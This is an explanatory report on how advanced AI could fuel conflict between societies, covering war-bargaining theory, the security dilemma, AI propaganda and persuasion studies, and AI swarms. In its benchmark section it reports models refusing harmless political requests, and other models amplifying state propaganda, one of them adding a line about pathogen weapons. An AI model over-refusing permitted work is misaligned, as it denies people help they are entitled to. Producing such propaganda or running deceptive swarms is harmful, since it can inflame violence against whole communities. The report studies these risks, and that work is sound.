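# Conflict between cultures and societies as a possible harm from advanced AI

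## What is this risk, and why do societies fight at all?

Advanced artificial intelligence (AI) could do great harm without malfunctioning, by making societies more hostile to each other, more fearful or better able to fight. A society here means a people with shared institutions, such as a nation or a large ethnic or religious community within or across states. Intercultural conflict is hostility or violence between groups that see themselves as divided by ethnicity, religion, language or way of life. It includes communal violence within a country and war between states. The risk from AI also includes wars between great powers over disputes that may have little to do with culture.

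Much research on the dangers of AI concerns technical failure, harm that arises because an AI system does not do what its makers or users intended. The gravest technical failure is loss of control, in which people can no longer correct or stop advanced AI systems. Conflict between societies is a different kind of problem. Two cases from the 2010s show the difference fairly clearly.

In 2016 the Internet Research Agency, a Russian organisation, ran an influence operation (an organised and usually concealed effort to shift the opinions of a chosen public) in the United States. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen, 2022) describes how the agency exploited Facebook's feed algorithm, the AI system that chooses which posts each user sees. The algorithm held people's attention, as Facebook had designed it to. The agency gathered like-minded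 users into large groups and then gradually made them more receptive to disinformation.

In early 2018 a self-driving test car operated by Uber hit and killed a pedestrian. Commentators at first blamed the car's vision system, but investigators later found that the car had detected the victim early enough for its emergency brake to prevent the crash. Uber's engineers had switched that brake off. They feared an over-sensitive brake would make the car look bad beside competitors' cars, and they wanted to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly thinking of closing the unit (Zwetsloot and Dafoe, 2019, *Thinking About Risks From AI*).

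The Uber crash counts as a technical failure because nobody at Uber intended the car to hit anyone. A car that did what its makers wanted would have been harmless. Making the feed algorithm work as its makers wanted would not have solved the propaganda problem, because a more capable and reliable algorithm would, if anything, have served the Internet Research Agency better.

### Accidents, misuse and structure

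When Zwetsloot and Dafoe wrote, most analysts sorted the dangers of AI into accidents, where a system behaves in a way nobody intended, and misuse, where a person uses a working system for a bad purpose. They thought this left out a great deal, because both categories focus on the last step before the harm, either the faulty system or the wrongdoer. They proposed also looking at structural risks, which come from how a technology changes incentives and relations between actors, without any single fault or wrongdoer behind them.

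Their historical example is the European railway system of 1914. Interlocking timetables forced governments into quick, all-or-nothing decisions about mobilising their armies. On one prominent reading, this helped turn a crisis full of defensive moves into a world war, though historians still argue about how much the railways mattered. If that reading is right, the railways contributed to the war while working as designed, without anyone misusing them.

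Zwetsloot and Dafoe's most developed AI example is about nuclear deterrence. A nuclear power deters attack because it could still retaliate after a first strike. AI that collects and analyzes sensor data might let a rival track the submarines and missiles needed to retaliate. A government that fears losing them has a reason to act early in a crisis, even if it only wants to defend itself, and this makes the dispute escalate faster. AI would then have made war more likely, even if the fighting itself involved no AI.

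Structure also affects how people build and use AI. Competition and fear for their unit, for example, led the Uber engineers to switch off the brake. Armed forces face the same pressure on a larger scale. Robert Work, a former US deputy defence secretary, told an interviewer that he could see the United States pursuing autonomous weapons only if its adversaries did so first and the speed of their machines put American forces at a disadvantage. Domestic regulators can at least try to relieve such pressure on a car company, but states have no higher authority to do this for them.

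The Uber case fits more than one heading, and this has caused some confusion about what the division is for. *Clarifications about structural risk from AI*, an essay on an online forum, treats structure as a perspective that one can take on any risk, including accidents and misuse. On that view, it makes little sense to ask what share of the danger from AI is "structural". A commenter objected to describing the Uber crash as just an accident, since the engineers had presumably known they were making the car less safe. The essay's author replied that it was partly an accident and partly the result of bad incentives, and settled for a simpler rule that things go wrong through malice, incompetence or bad incentives, often in combination.

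That rule suits intercultural conflict quite well. The 2016 campaign was plainly misuse, but it relied on a business model that rewards whatever holds attention. An arms build-up between frightened neighbours might involve no malice and no incompetence. The essay also has a useful term, "'non-AI' risks partly caused by AI", for dangers that people seldom classify as AI risks. In these cases, the last step before the harm, such as a missile launch or a riot, need not involve an AI system. Most of the wars and massacres that AI might help cause would belong in this group.

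Perhaps for this reason, surveys of AI risk tend to split this subject across several categories. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), the most prominent international assessment, sorts the risks into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks. It puts influence and manipulation under malicious use, lists effects on the labour market and on human autonomy as the systemic risks, and has no chapter on war. Bengio and colleagues deliberately limited its scope to risks that arise at the frontier of AI capabilities, so we can infer little from the omission about how serious they think war would be.

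Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, treats conflict as a separate category, "geopolitical risk", and compares it with five other catastrophic risks. Chin classes an AI-assisted biological attack as intended, and as a direct effect of someone misusing a capable system. Chin attributes sudden loss of control to one very capable system acting alone. War arising from an AI race is classed as an unintended second-order effect, because the race raises tension until almost any event could start the fighting. Chin concludes that the remedies lie more in managing relations between states than in changing how companies build and release AI. This is plausible for the race but seems too strong for propaganda and weapons, where design choices clearly matter.

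### AI as a risk factor

AI can also be described as a risk factor, meaning something that makes a catastrophe more likely without directly causing it. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen take the idea from the philosopher Toby Ord, who applied it to existential catastrophes, which destroy humanity's long-term potential. The usual example of a risk factor is war between great powers. Such a war might not itself destroy that potential, but it could push the countries involved to use nuclear or biological weapons, or to fund the invention of worse ones.

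Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen describe several ways that AI that already existed in 2022, or was close to deployment, could contribute to conflict between societies without reaching human level. They think a sense of an AI arms race could lead to something like a cold war, which would raise the chance of physical conflict and draw attention and money away from other dangers. AI that ranks posts and search results by how much they engage people could deepen polarisation, leaving legislatures less able to compromise and the public less able to act together in an emergency. They also discuss cyberattacks between states, and surveillance that could entrench a repressive government.

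The paper presents this as a hypothesis. It maps causal connections without assigning them probabilities, and it deliberately leaves out how AI might reduce the same risks. It therefore gives good reason to examine each route, but very little reason to think that any particular one poses a large risk. Its measure of importance is also narrow for this report. A civil war that kills two hundred thousand people barely threatens humanity's long-term future, but it is still a disaster. Conflict between societies matters both for the harm it does directly and for the other harms it makes more likely.

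Conflict between societies makes technical failure more likely. Governments or companies that believe they are in a race have a reason to skimp on safety work, including alignment, which means making an AI system pursue the aims its makers or users intend. Success at alignment would not reliably reduce the danger of conflict, much of which would remain. *Against racing to AGI (2025)* argues that solving alignment for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches skilled people at most mental work, would remove the risk that misaligned systems seize power but not the risk that people misuse aligned ones. It adds that reducing the first risk may even increase the second, because actors who stop worrying about an AI takeover may become more willing to misuse their systems.

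*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI (2025)* reaches a similar conclusion from the behaviour of the systems themselves. If AI agents faithfully serve users with opposed interests, the agents will compete as well as cooperate, much as people do. The paper defines conflict broadly, as any outcome in which at least one party could have done better without leaving the others worse off. War fits this definition very well, which makes it hard to explain why societies fight when a better outcome was available.

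### The puzzle of war

Wars destroy lives and property, so both sides would have been better off agreeing beforehand to whatever result the fighting produced. In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), the political scientist James Fearon's central question is what stops them from finding a settlement that both prefer to a fight.

Two simple explanations for war are that leaders may be irrational and that they may enjoy its gains while soldiers and citizens bear the losses. Fearon thought the second was very important in practice, but he set both aside to ask whether war could still happen between rational sides that each act as a unit. His answer has become the standard starting point for work on the subject.

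Suppose two sides, A and B, dispute a prize worth 100. A has a 0.6 chance of winning a war, the winner takes the whole prize, and each side loses 10 by fighting. Fighting is then worth 0.6 × 100 − 10 = 50 to A, so A should accept any settlement that gives it more than 50. Fighting is worth 0.4 × 100 − 10 = 30 to B, so B should accept any settlement that leaves it more than 30, which means A gets less than 70. Any division that gives A between 50 and 70 is therefore better for both sides than war.

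This set of peaceful settlements that both sides prefer to war is the bargaining range. In general, if the prize is worth 1, A's chance of winning is p, and the costs of war are a for A and b for B, the range for A's share runs from p − a to p + b. Its width is a + b, the total cost of the war. The costs of fighting therefore create the range, and the balance of strength only determines where it lies. A strong side can expect a better deal than a weak one, but superiority alone gives neither side a reason to fight.

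The result needs three assumptions. There must be a true chance of victory, even if the sides disagree about what it is. Neither side can prefer a coin toss for the whole prize to a certain half of it (Fearon allows that Hitler may have had this preference). And the sides must be able to divide the prize. Under these assumptions a peaceful bargain always exists, so several familiar explanations of war are incomplete. Someone who explains a war by showing that each side expected to gain from fighting, or that no world government was there to stop them, still has to show what kept them from the bargain.

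### Why settlements fail

The sides may disagree about who would win. Suppose the prize is still 100 and war still costs each side 10, but A puts its chance of victory at 0.8 while B puts A's chance at 0.5. A now expects 80 − 10 = 70 from war and demands at least 70. B expects 50 − 10 = 40 and concedes at most 60, so no settlement is acceptable to both. This happens because their estimates differ by 30 points on a prize of 100, which is more than the combined cost of war, 20. If war cost each side only 5, a disagreement of just over 10 points would be enough to rule out a settlement.

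Disagreement alone doesn't fully explain why societies fight, because rational leaders who reach different estimates must have different information, which they could share. Fearon argues that each side also has a reason to lie. A government that seems stronger or more determined than it is will get better terms, so its rival discounts whatever it says. If a government risks nothing by saying it is ready to fight, weak and strong governments will all say so, and the claim carries no information.

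His main example is Japan and Russia before their war of 1904. Russian leaders were nearly certain they would win, and most European observers agreed. The Japanese chief of staff put Japan's odds at fifty-fifty if it attacked at once. Japan had far better intelligence about Russian forces in the region, and it knew how much its own army had improved over the previous decade. Telling the Russians this might have brought the concessions Japan had sought in repeated offers. But the Russians had no reason to believe Japan's claims about its strength, and explaining the plan of attack would have ruined it.

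The sides can also agree about their relative strength and still misjudge each other's willingness to fight. Suppose again that both put A's chance of winning at 0.6, but A does not know whether B's losses from fighting would be 10 or 30. B will concede up to 70 in the first case and up to 90 in the second. If A demands 70, it gets 70 for certain. If A demands 90, it gets 90 when B's losses would be high and a war worth 50 to A when they would be low. If A thinks there is a 60 per cent chance that B's losses would be high, demanding 90 is worth 0.6 × 90 + 0.4 × 50 = 74 on average, which is better than 70. A rational A therefore demands 90 and accepts a 40 per cent chance of war.

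Something like this happened in July 1914. Russia's foreign minister warned Germany's ambassador on 21 July that Russia could not stand by if Austria-Hungary threatened Serbia or took military action against it. The German secretary of state had already predicted "some blustering in St. Petersburg", and Berlin treated the warning as bluster. To be believed, a government has to do something a bluffer would avoid, such as mobilising troops, and such steps carry their own risk of war. Small peoples sometimes fight a losing war against a much larger power because it could earn them a reputation for being hard to subdue. Fearon mentions the Finns and the Chechens as examples.

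Settlements can fail even when neither side hides anything, because one side may be unable to promise credibly that it will not use its future strength. This is called a commitment problem. It arises most clearly when one side is growing stronger, since the other may prefer to fight now rather than accept whatever terms its rival can impose later. The same lack of trust can also prevent a settlement when strength is steady, if a side would gain from a surprise attack.

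Suppose A would win with a chance of 0.75 if it struck first but only 0.45 if B did, with war still costing each side 10. Striking first is worth 65 to A, so A will keep to a settlement only if it gets at least that much. Striking first is worth 45 to B, so B will keep to a settlement only if A gets no more than 55. Both would be better off with a settlement that gave A 60 than with a war, but neither can trust the other to respect it. Fearon compares them to two gunslingers who would both rather live in peace than face a gunfight, but who would each shoot the other in the back given the chance. An effective sheriff would solve the problem by enforcing the peace.

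He doubted that first-strike advantages often get this large. European leaders in 1914 seem to have held extreme views about the value of attacking first, but even they did not conclude that war was unavoidable whatever the diplomats agreed. He thought such advantages more often narrow the bargaining range, and the other obstacles then prevent a settlement.

Fearon's last explanation is that the prize may be indivisible. Two candidates cannot share a throne, and two religious communities may each insist on sole possession of a holy site. He found this explanation the least convincing. Most disputes have many parts, and the parties can add money, trade one issue against another, take turns or draw lots, as Mafia bosses have apparently done to share out construction contracts. He suspected that when leaders can't divide something, the reason is usually domestic politics. Princes once bought,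 sold and partitioned land quite freely, but nationalism has made that much harder. Powell (2006) went further and argued that indivisible stakes are really a commitment problem. A lottery could give each side a chance at the throne, but the loser has no reason to respect the draw if fighting still looks worthwhile.

Fearon's model probably fits hostility between cultures less well than war between states, because communities are not unitary actors and the anger and pride he left out are likely to matter more in a riot than in a cabinet meeting. He does mention one such bias, in which leaders come to believe their own side's rhetoric about the superior courage of its soldiers. In the numerical example, that belief would raise A's estimate from 0.6 towards 0.8, and the bargaining range would close just as it does when the error comes from secrecy. The model is therefore useful even where people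 are not very rational, because it shows how large an error must be to prevent a settlement. Whether cultural difference itself causes war is a separate question.

### The security dilemma

Fear can build up between groups that want nothing from each other. In a security dilemma, what one side does to protect itself makes the other feel threatened. The other side responds in kind, and both may end up less safe than before. Posen (1993), in *The Security Dilemma and Ethnic Conflict*, names two conditions that make the dilemma especially severe. One is that defensive forces look the same as offensive ones, so a side cannot show that its intentions are peaceful. The other is that attacking works better than defending, which gives an advantage to whoever attacks first.

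Political scientists had developed the idea for relations between states. Posen applied it to ethnic and religious groups whose shared state had collapsed, as Yugoslavia and the Soviet Union just had. People who had relied on a common police force and army suddenly had to protect themselves and judge whether the neighbouring group was a threat, and whether they should act before the threat grew.

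Both of his conditions tend to hold in that situation. Newly independent groups have few heavy weapons, so their military strength depends mainly on the number and commitment of the people they can mobilise. A strong group identity is therefore a military asset, and the neighbours can't tell whether it will be used for defence or attack. Geography often favours the attacker. Where some members of a group live in scattered pockets of another group's territory, their kin may conclude that only a fast offensive can save them. Small armed bands can also drive out unarmed villagers easily, and each attack confirms the other side's fears.

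Each group judges its neighbours' intentions by how they behaved the last time nobody restrained them. The available history is usually poor, because the old regime suppressed or manipulated it, families exaggerated it as they passed it on by word of mouth, and politicians then retold it in speeches to mobilise supporters. Propagandists and the mass media spread these accounts further. The neighbouring group sees this and does the same.

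Posen's main case is the conflict between Croats and Serbs. By the estimates he uses, almost 500,000 Serbs and about 200,000 Croats died in Yugoslavia during the Second World War, and the Croatian fascist movement killed many of the Serbs. In the spring of 1990 the authorities in Croatia redefined the republic's Serbs as a minority and asked them to take a loyalty oath. In August, Serbs in Dalmatia held a referendum on cultural autonomy and guarded it with armed roadblocks. By October the Yugoslav army had begun to impound the heavy weapons of Croatia's territorial defence forces, and the Croats sped up their own preparations. Each side could describe most of its moves as precautions, but the other had good reason to see them as threats.

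He contrasted this with Russia and Ukraine, where he saw much less danger. The two peoples had no comparable record of killing each other, the 12 million Russians in Ukraine did not live in small isolated pockets, and the nuclear weapons left on Ukrainian soil made any attack very risky. He warned that Russian nationalists might become much more assertive once the last of those weapons was gone. Ukraine gave them up in the 1990s, and Russia seized Crimea in 2014 and launched a full-scale invasion in 2022. This sequence fits his warning but is weak evidence for the theory, because the security dilemma only explains wars that start from fear, and ambition can cause an invasion just as easily.

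The main difficulty in applying the security dilemma to ethnic conflict is that some leaders stir up hatred to stay in power, and some regimes are themselves the danger from which their people need protection. Somalia's state, for example, collapsed largely because of the conduct of Siad Barre's regime, which seems different from groups frightening each other unintentionally. *The Intra-State Security Dilemma* (Roe, 1999) reviewed attempts to apply the concept within states and distinguished work on "ethnic security dilemmas" from work on "insecurity dilemmas". Posen argued that where the dilemma is sharp, very little rabble-rousing is enough to produce a dangerous situation. If he is right, propaganda that would be a nuisance in a stable country could be lethal in one where people no longer trust the police and courts.

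Fearon's more basic objection was that the fear caused by a neighbour's arming does not by itself explain why the two sides fail to strike a bargain. But the two accounts fit together better than this suggests, because the conditions that make arming frightening also make bargaining harder. When attack has the advantage over defence, each side gains by striking first, and neither can credibly promise not to. When offensive and defensive forces look alike, each side's intentions are private information that it can't credibly reveal. And when the state weakens, no court or police force can hold a majority to its promise to respect a minority's rights.

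Scholars also disagree about how much the intensity of the dilemma varies. Posen argues that it depends on military technology, geography and history, so it could rise or fall as AI changes military technology. Rosato (2026) argues in *Competition Under the Security Dilemma* that great powers always face the dilemma and that it almost always makes them compete. If so, AI would not start or end the rivalry between the strongest states, although it could still change what they compete over and how easily competition turns into war. Because Rosato's argument is about great powers, Posen's conditions could still matter a good deal for weaker neighbours and for groups within a state.

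### Where AI could enter

Propaganda, surveillance, weapons and the race to build the most capable AI could each affect different parts of this picture:

- Propaganda could inflate a group's view of its own strength, blacken the history by which it judges its neighbours, and make compromise over land or holy places politically impossible.
- Surveillance could shrink private information, which should help peace. It could also reveal where a rival's forces are hidden and so reward a first strike, and at home it could give a government powers that a minority cannot trust it not to abuse.
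- Weapons that use AI could make war cheaper for the side that starts it, which narrows the bargaining range, or increase the advantage of striking first. New systems with no record in battle also make it harder for the two sides to agree on who would win.
- The AI race mainly raises commitment problems. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, an online essay that applies Fearon's causes to the race, sees a significant risk of pre-emptive war. *Demonstrating Restraint (2026)* models a state that tries to prove it would not use a decisive lead to violate a rival's sovereignty, since the rival might otherwise attack to prevent that lead.

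## Can AI-made propaganda turn groups against each other?

Propaganda causes violence between groups only if somebody produces it, it reaches people, enough of them believe it, they come to hate or fear the other group more, and some of them act on that. AI already makes propaganda much cheaper to produce, and large experiments show that talking with an AI system changes people's political attitudes. There is much less evidence about the later steps. Nobody has shown that AI-made propaganda caused mass violence, although there is good evidence that propaganda in an older medium helped to cause it.

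### Radio in Rwanda, Facebook in Myanmar

In 1994 Hutu extremists in Rwanda organised the killing of at least half a million people, most of them Tutsi, in about a hundred days. A popular radio station, RTLM, urged its listeners to join the killing. The economist David Yanagizawa-Drott (2014) estimated the station's effect in *Propaganda and Conflict*. Rwanda's hills block radio signals, so some villages could hear RTLM while otherwise similar villages could not. He compared participation in the two groups of villages, measured by the number of people local courts later prosecuted. He attributed about 51,000 perpetrators, roughly 10 per cent of the total, to the broadcasts.

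Part of that effect came from people who had not heard the station. When more people in a village could listen, militia violence also rose in neighbouring villages, and this spillover accounted for more of the militia violence than direct reception did.

Ten per cent is tens of thousands of killers, but it also means that about nine in ten would have taken part without the station. The country had a civil war, organised militias and a government that backed the killing, so conditions for propaganda could hardly have been better. *What Is the Relationship between Hate Radio and Violence?* (Straus 2007) draws on interviews with convicted perpetrators and concludes that face-to-face pressure mattered more than the radio.

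In Myanmar, propaganda spread on Facebook, which used an algorithm to choose what users saw in their feeds. In July 2014 a false accusation of rape against a Muslim tea-shop owner in Mandalay spread on the platform, and two people died in the riots that followed. In August 2017 the army began a campaign of killing and arson that drove more than 700,000 Rohingya, a mostly Muslim minority, into Bangladesh. United Nations investigators reported in 2018 that Facebook had been useful to people who wanted to spread hatred. After an outside review that year, Facebook accepted that it had not done enough to stop people from using the platform to incite violence. Amnesty International argued in 2022 that the company's algorithms had made things substantially worse by promoting hateful posts.

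There is no estimate for Myanmar like the one for Rwanda. The army planned and carried out the 2017 campaign, and it probably could have done so without Facebook. The case is good evidence that a platform can spread hatred in the years before a massacre, but it provides little evidence of how many fewer people would have died without Facebook.

### Producing it

Propaganda used to take a lot of paid labour. Wack, Ehrett and colleagues (2025), in *Generative propaganda*, studied a real operation that handed much of this work to a large language model, an AI system that is trained on vast amounts of text and can converse, write and reason. The operation was Russian and ran DC Weekly, a site that posed as an American news outlet. Until September 2023, the site mostly copied articles from a few partisan sites, changing little more than the name of the source. On 20 September it switched to AI-written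 versions. The date is clear because the operators carelessly published some of the model's notes, including one that an article favoured Republicans and put Democrats in a negative light.

The researchers collected 22,889 articles from April to November 2023. After the switch, the site published 2.4 times as many articles a day as in its busier earlier period, and covered a wider range of topics. The researchers tested ten articles about the war in Ukraine from before the switch and ten from after it on 880 American adults. Both sets moved readers towards the author's thesis. The AI-assisted articles were slightly less persuasive, but the difference was not statistically significant, and readers found the site equally credible.

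Other things at DC Weekly may have changed in the same week, and a survey of 880 people could miss a small loss of quality. The result still looks like fairly solid evidence that AI cut the cost of propaganda without making it worse. The extra articles probably served mainly to make the site look like a working newspaper. Its main propaganda was a dozen or so invented stories, mostly about Ukrainian corruption. Tens of thousands of social media users and members of the US Congress repeated one of them, which claimed that President Zelensky had bought yachts.

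AI companies can train their models to refuse this kind of work, but the results vary widely. In *InfoOps Bench*, Quelle, Bright and colleagues (2026) asked 17 models to write social media posts promoting claims from Russian, Chinese and Iranian state-backed outlets. Their four prompts ranged from a plain request to one that cast the model as a news influencer or campaigner. Each model's integrity score was the share of responses in which it neither repeated the claim at full strength nor made it more harmful. In July 2026 the scores ranged from 9.3 per cent for Mistral's Ministral 14B to 91.0 per cent for Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5.

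The three Ministral models made the claims worse in more than 60 per cent of their responses. One of them added a line about weaponising deadly pathogens to a claim that had not mentioned it. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol wrote a post every time but never made a claim worse, and toned the claim down in 35 per cent of cases.

A high score can also reflect a general reluctance to write about politics. Claude Haiku 4.5 complied with only 70 per cent of requests to post harmless facts, such as that France hosted the 2024 Olympics. The Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Flash complied with 96 per cent of those requests but only 18 per cent of requests to post well-documented criticism of China, so part of its caution looks like censorship.

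A propagandist needs only one willing model, so the lowest scores matter more than the average. The Ministral models are small, and anyone can download and run them without a company monitoring their use. Quelle and colleagues tested only English prompts, and they think models probably comply more often in other languages. Their benchmark measures whether models will help, but not whether anyone believes the result.

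### Reaching people

More propaganda does not necessarily reach more people. Felix Simon, Sacha Altay and Hugo Mercier (2023) made the best-known sceptical case on this point in *Misinformation reloaded?*. They argued that misinformation was already abundant before generative AI, and that most people saw little of it because they were not looking for it. A small and very partisan minority consumed most of it and could already find as much as they wanted. The researchers expected better quality to change little, since propagandists could already make convincing fakes and seldom needed to. They also doubted that tailoring messages to individuals would add much.

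The Internet Research Agency's record in 2016 supports them. *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (Schroeder, Cha and colleagues, 2025) cites research which found that 1 per cent of Twitter users saw 70 per cent of the agency's content there, with no detectable effect on opinions or turnout. The paper adds that the agency also wanted to spread distrust and uncertainty, which are harder to measure. Descriptions of how carefully the agency cultivated Facebook groups show what it tried to do, but can easily be mistaken for evidence that it worked.

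War changes the sceptics' argument about demand, because millions of people who normally ignore politics start looking for footage, and there is never enough real footage to meet that demand. The BBC's *Israel-Iran conflict unleashes wave of AI disinformation* reported that the three most viewed fake videos journalists found during the 2025 fighting between Israel and Iran had over 100 million views between them. Many of the AI-made clips exaggerated Iran's military strength.

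The volume of AI fakes grew when the United States and Israel attacked Iran in 2026. Jewish News' *AI fakes and recycled war footage flood social media amid Iran conflict* summarises a BBC Verify analysis, which found that AI-made footage and fabricated satellite images of the war drew hundreds of millions of views. A BBC Verify journalist said on 4 March that the war might already hold the record for viral AI fakes, and the EBU's *AI on the frontlines* reports that people were also dismissing real images as false. Fake drone footage and invented statements also spread, according to the Reuters Institute's *Trolling, memes and deepfakes*.

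Individuals as well as governments produced this material. *How misinformation and AI deepfakes on social media are reshaping the Iran war* (Ward, 2026) describes state narratives mixed with the work of individuals who wanted clicks, and UNB's *AI-generated misinformation about Iran war spreads widely online* describes creators who used AI tools to earn money from the war. Platforms that pay for views therefore gave people with no stake in the conflict a reason to inflame it.

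These numbers count against the claim that most people seldom meet such material, at least in wartime. They count less against the claim that AI adds little, because old footage with false captions, which needs no AI, also circulated widely. View counts also don't measure belief, and one person can account for many views. If the fakes did convince people, Fearon's bargaining model suggests why that would matter. A public that believes fake footage of its own side sinking ships and shooting down jets will think the war is going better than it is, and its leaders will find it harder to accept the terms that the real balance of strength would justify. Nobody seems to have measured whether this happened in Iran, Israel or the United States.

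### Changing minds

There is much better evidence on whether AI can persuade people once it has their attention. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, *Science*, 2025) had 76,977 British adults talk with one of 19 language models about one of 707 political issues. The model tried to persuade them using one of eight strategies, chosen at random. Participants rated their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation, which lasted nine minutes on average. The researchers compared the results with those of a control group that had no persuasive conversation.

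The average condition moved people by 9.4 points. A conversation was 41 to 52 per cent more persuasive than a 200-word message written by the same model. One month later, 36 to 42 per cent of the effect of talking to GPT-4o remained.

The most persuasive strategy was to pile up facts and evidence. It moved people by 10.6 points, against 8.3 for a bare instruction to be as persuasive as possible, and each additional checkable claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion. But when the researchers told the March 2025 version of GPT-4o to use information, the share of its claims that were accurate fell from 78 to 62 per cent. Lying did not seem to explain the added persuasion, because a model told to fabricate made more false claims but was no more persuasive. The errors look more like a by-product of making so many claims.

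The researchers found that tailoring the conversation to the individual added only 0.43 points, which supports the sceptics. But cheap additional training helped a lot. They trained a second model to predict which replies would change minds, and used it to choose among at least 12 candidate replies at each turn. This raised the persuasive effect of a small model that anyone can download from about 6 points to about 9, roughly level with a much larger commercial model. A militia or a fringe party could plausibly afford this training.

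*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), by Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, compared AI with several kinds of human persuader in 18,978 text conversations. AI beat ordinary members of the public by 8.2 points and elite debaters, four of them world champions, by 4.6. The debaters had chosen the issues, had prepared for about eight hours each and could win up to £1,000. Coaching them with the AI that had beaten them did not close the gap. The AI normally wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. When the researchers limited the AI to human length and speed, it only tied with the coached debaters.

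False claims persuaded participants about as well as true ones, and those who heard more false claims were hardly more likely to think their partner had made things up.

Most of the effect had faded when the researchers contacted participants again five to ten months later. AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, too small to distinguish from zero. One conversation therefore has only a small lasting effect, and no one yet knows whether the effects of many conversations add up.

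The sceptics were probably wrong to expect that better quality would change little, because a chatbot that can converse tirelessly is a different product from a fake news article. But they may still be right that people's attention is hard to get. Both sets of experiments paid people to take part, and it is hard to imagine frightened or angry people choosing to spend fifteen minutes debating a stranger's chatbot. Chatbots that people already use are the exception. Hundreds of millions of people talk to one every week, sometimes about politics, so whoever controls one already has an audience.

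The experiments also dealt with ordinary British policy questions and did not test whether AI could make one ethnic or religious group despise another. *Interactions with large language models increase support for refugees* (2026) indicates that AI can also make people more favourable toward another group. *The persuasive power of large language models* (2026) suggests that where people think a model comes from may have little effect on how persuasive it is.

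### Making groups hostile

Changing someone's mind about a policy such as rail fares doesn't necessarily make them hostile to another group. The closest thing to a direct test of hostility is a field experiment on X, formerly Twitter, in the summer of 2024. Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024), in *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, recruited 1,256 American Democrats and Republicans who agreed to install a browser extension. For a week, the extension used a language model to find posts that expressed contempt for the other party or support for undemocratic practices, and moved them up or down the feed.

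Participants who saw more of these posts rated their feelings towards the other party about 2.5 degrees colder on a scale from 0 to 100, while those who saw fewer rated them about 2.1 degrees warmer. The researchers estimated that each change was roughly equal to three years of the long-run trend in American polarisation. An average of only 11 extra posts a day produced the colder feelings. Participants also reported more anger and sadness while scrolling, but these effects had disappeared by the end of the study.

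The experiment used AI to sort posts and did not test posts written by AI. Given how DC Weekly's articles performed, there is no strong reason to think AI-written posts would work worse, but nobody has checked. A drop of 2.5 degrees is also a long way from wanting someone dead, and the conflict between Democrats and Republicans is different from the one between Hutu and Tutsi.

Dislike may be the wrong thing to measure. Posen argues that groups attack out of fear, which they base on stories about what their neighbours did in the past. The Mandalay rumour worked this way. A convincing video of an attack that never happened could do the same within hours, and its effect would not need to last five months. This is very hard to test because no ethics board would let researchers show people in a tense town a fake video of a massacre by a neighbouring group.

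### Getting people to act

AI can persuade people to take small political actions. For *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026), Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues recruited 14,779 British adults and had AI models try to persuade them to sign real petitions on subjects such as nuclear disarmament and animal welfare. To sign, people had to go to another website and enter their name and email address. Conversations of about seven minutes raised the share of people who signed by 12.8 percentage points in one study and 19.7 points in the other.

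Conversations that piled up facts changed attitudes the most, but they raised signing the least of the eight strategies, by 16.2 points. Mixing all the techniques raised it the most, by 23.7 points. Signing rose mainly among people who already agreed with the cause, while attitudes changed mainly among those who did not.

Even if only a small partisan minority consumes hateful propaganda, as sceptics argue, it could still help start a riot. That takes only a few hundred people who already hate the other side and have not yet acted on it. The small audience is therefore more reassuring about elections than about violence. There is some evidence of this from Germany. *Fanning the Flames of Hate* (Müller and Schwarz, 2021) found that anti-refugee posts on Facebook predicted attacks on refugees, especially in towns where more people used the platform. The study used the timing of Facebook and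 internet outages to check that the platform itself contributed.

Signing a petition takes little effort, however, while killing a neighbour usually means breaking a strong taboo and risking prison or death. Hackenburg and colleagues warn against assuming that their petition results extend to more demanding or riskier behaviour. In Rwanda, the people who drew others into the killing were mostly officials, militiamen and neighbours who came to the door. AI propaganda might make it easier for such people to recruit others, but no experiment has measured by how much, and probably none ever will.

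### AI swarms

An AI swarm is a large number of AI-run accounts with lasting identities that coordinate and adapt to carry out one influence campaign. Schroeder and colleagues' fuller definition adds that the accounts remember past exchanges, vary their tone while pursuing shared aims, respond in real time to what people say, work across platforms and need little human supervision. Older networks of automated accounts were fairly easy to spot because they mostly repeated the same slogans on a schedule.

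Swarms of AI-run accounts could in principle get people's attention by joining groups where they already spend time, rather than asking them to come and debate. The accounts would behave like ordinary members for months. They could map who listens to whom, test thousands of small variations on a message and keep whatever worked. Because people judge what is normal partly by what others around them seem to think, a few hundred apparently independent accounts could make a fringe view look common. A swarm could also give each community its own version of events, in language familiar to that community, so that the two sides no longer have enough common ground for a debate. Its operators could also harass moderates until they withdraw from public life.

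All of this is still a forecast. Schroeder, Lutscher and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms*, reported in October 2026 that there was no clear evidence of fully autonomous swarms running influence operations at scale. They set out a ladder with four levels:

- People use AI to write, translate or vary their messages.
- People direct a set of AI personas with distinct identities.
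- AI agents adjust messages and targets to the response, with less supervision.
- AI agents also revise the campaign's intermediate goals.

DC Weekly belongs on the lowest level. Operations that combine AI and human work are expected to come before autonomous ones. AI would produce material in bulk and translate it, while people would supply judgement, local knowledge and accounts that others already trust.

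The lack of evidence is only mildly reassuring, because a good swarm would be hard to detect. Attempts to fill the gap have made little progress. *IO Factory* (Olejnik, Dong and colleagues, 2026) simulated campaigns with up to 100,000 AI agents and could trace which posts shifted the simulated public, but it does not present this as an estimate of real-world persuasion. *Amplification to Synthesis* (Cho and Yoon, 2026) compared 2016 posts by Russian trolls with 2024 posts about the US election, found far less copying in 2024, and interpreted this as consistent with generative AI. But the 2024 posts were a general collection that nobody had traced to an influence operation, so there may be less copying just because ordinary people write their own posts.

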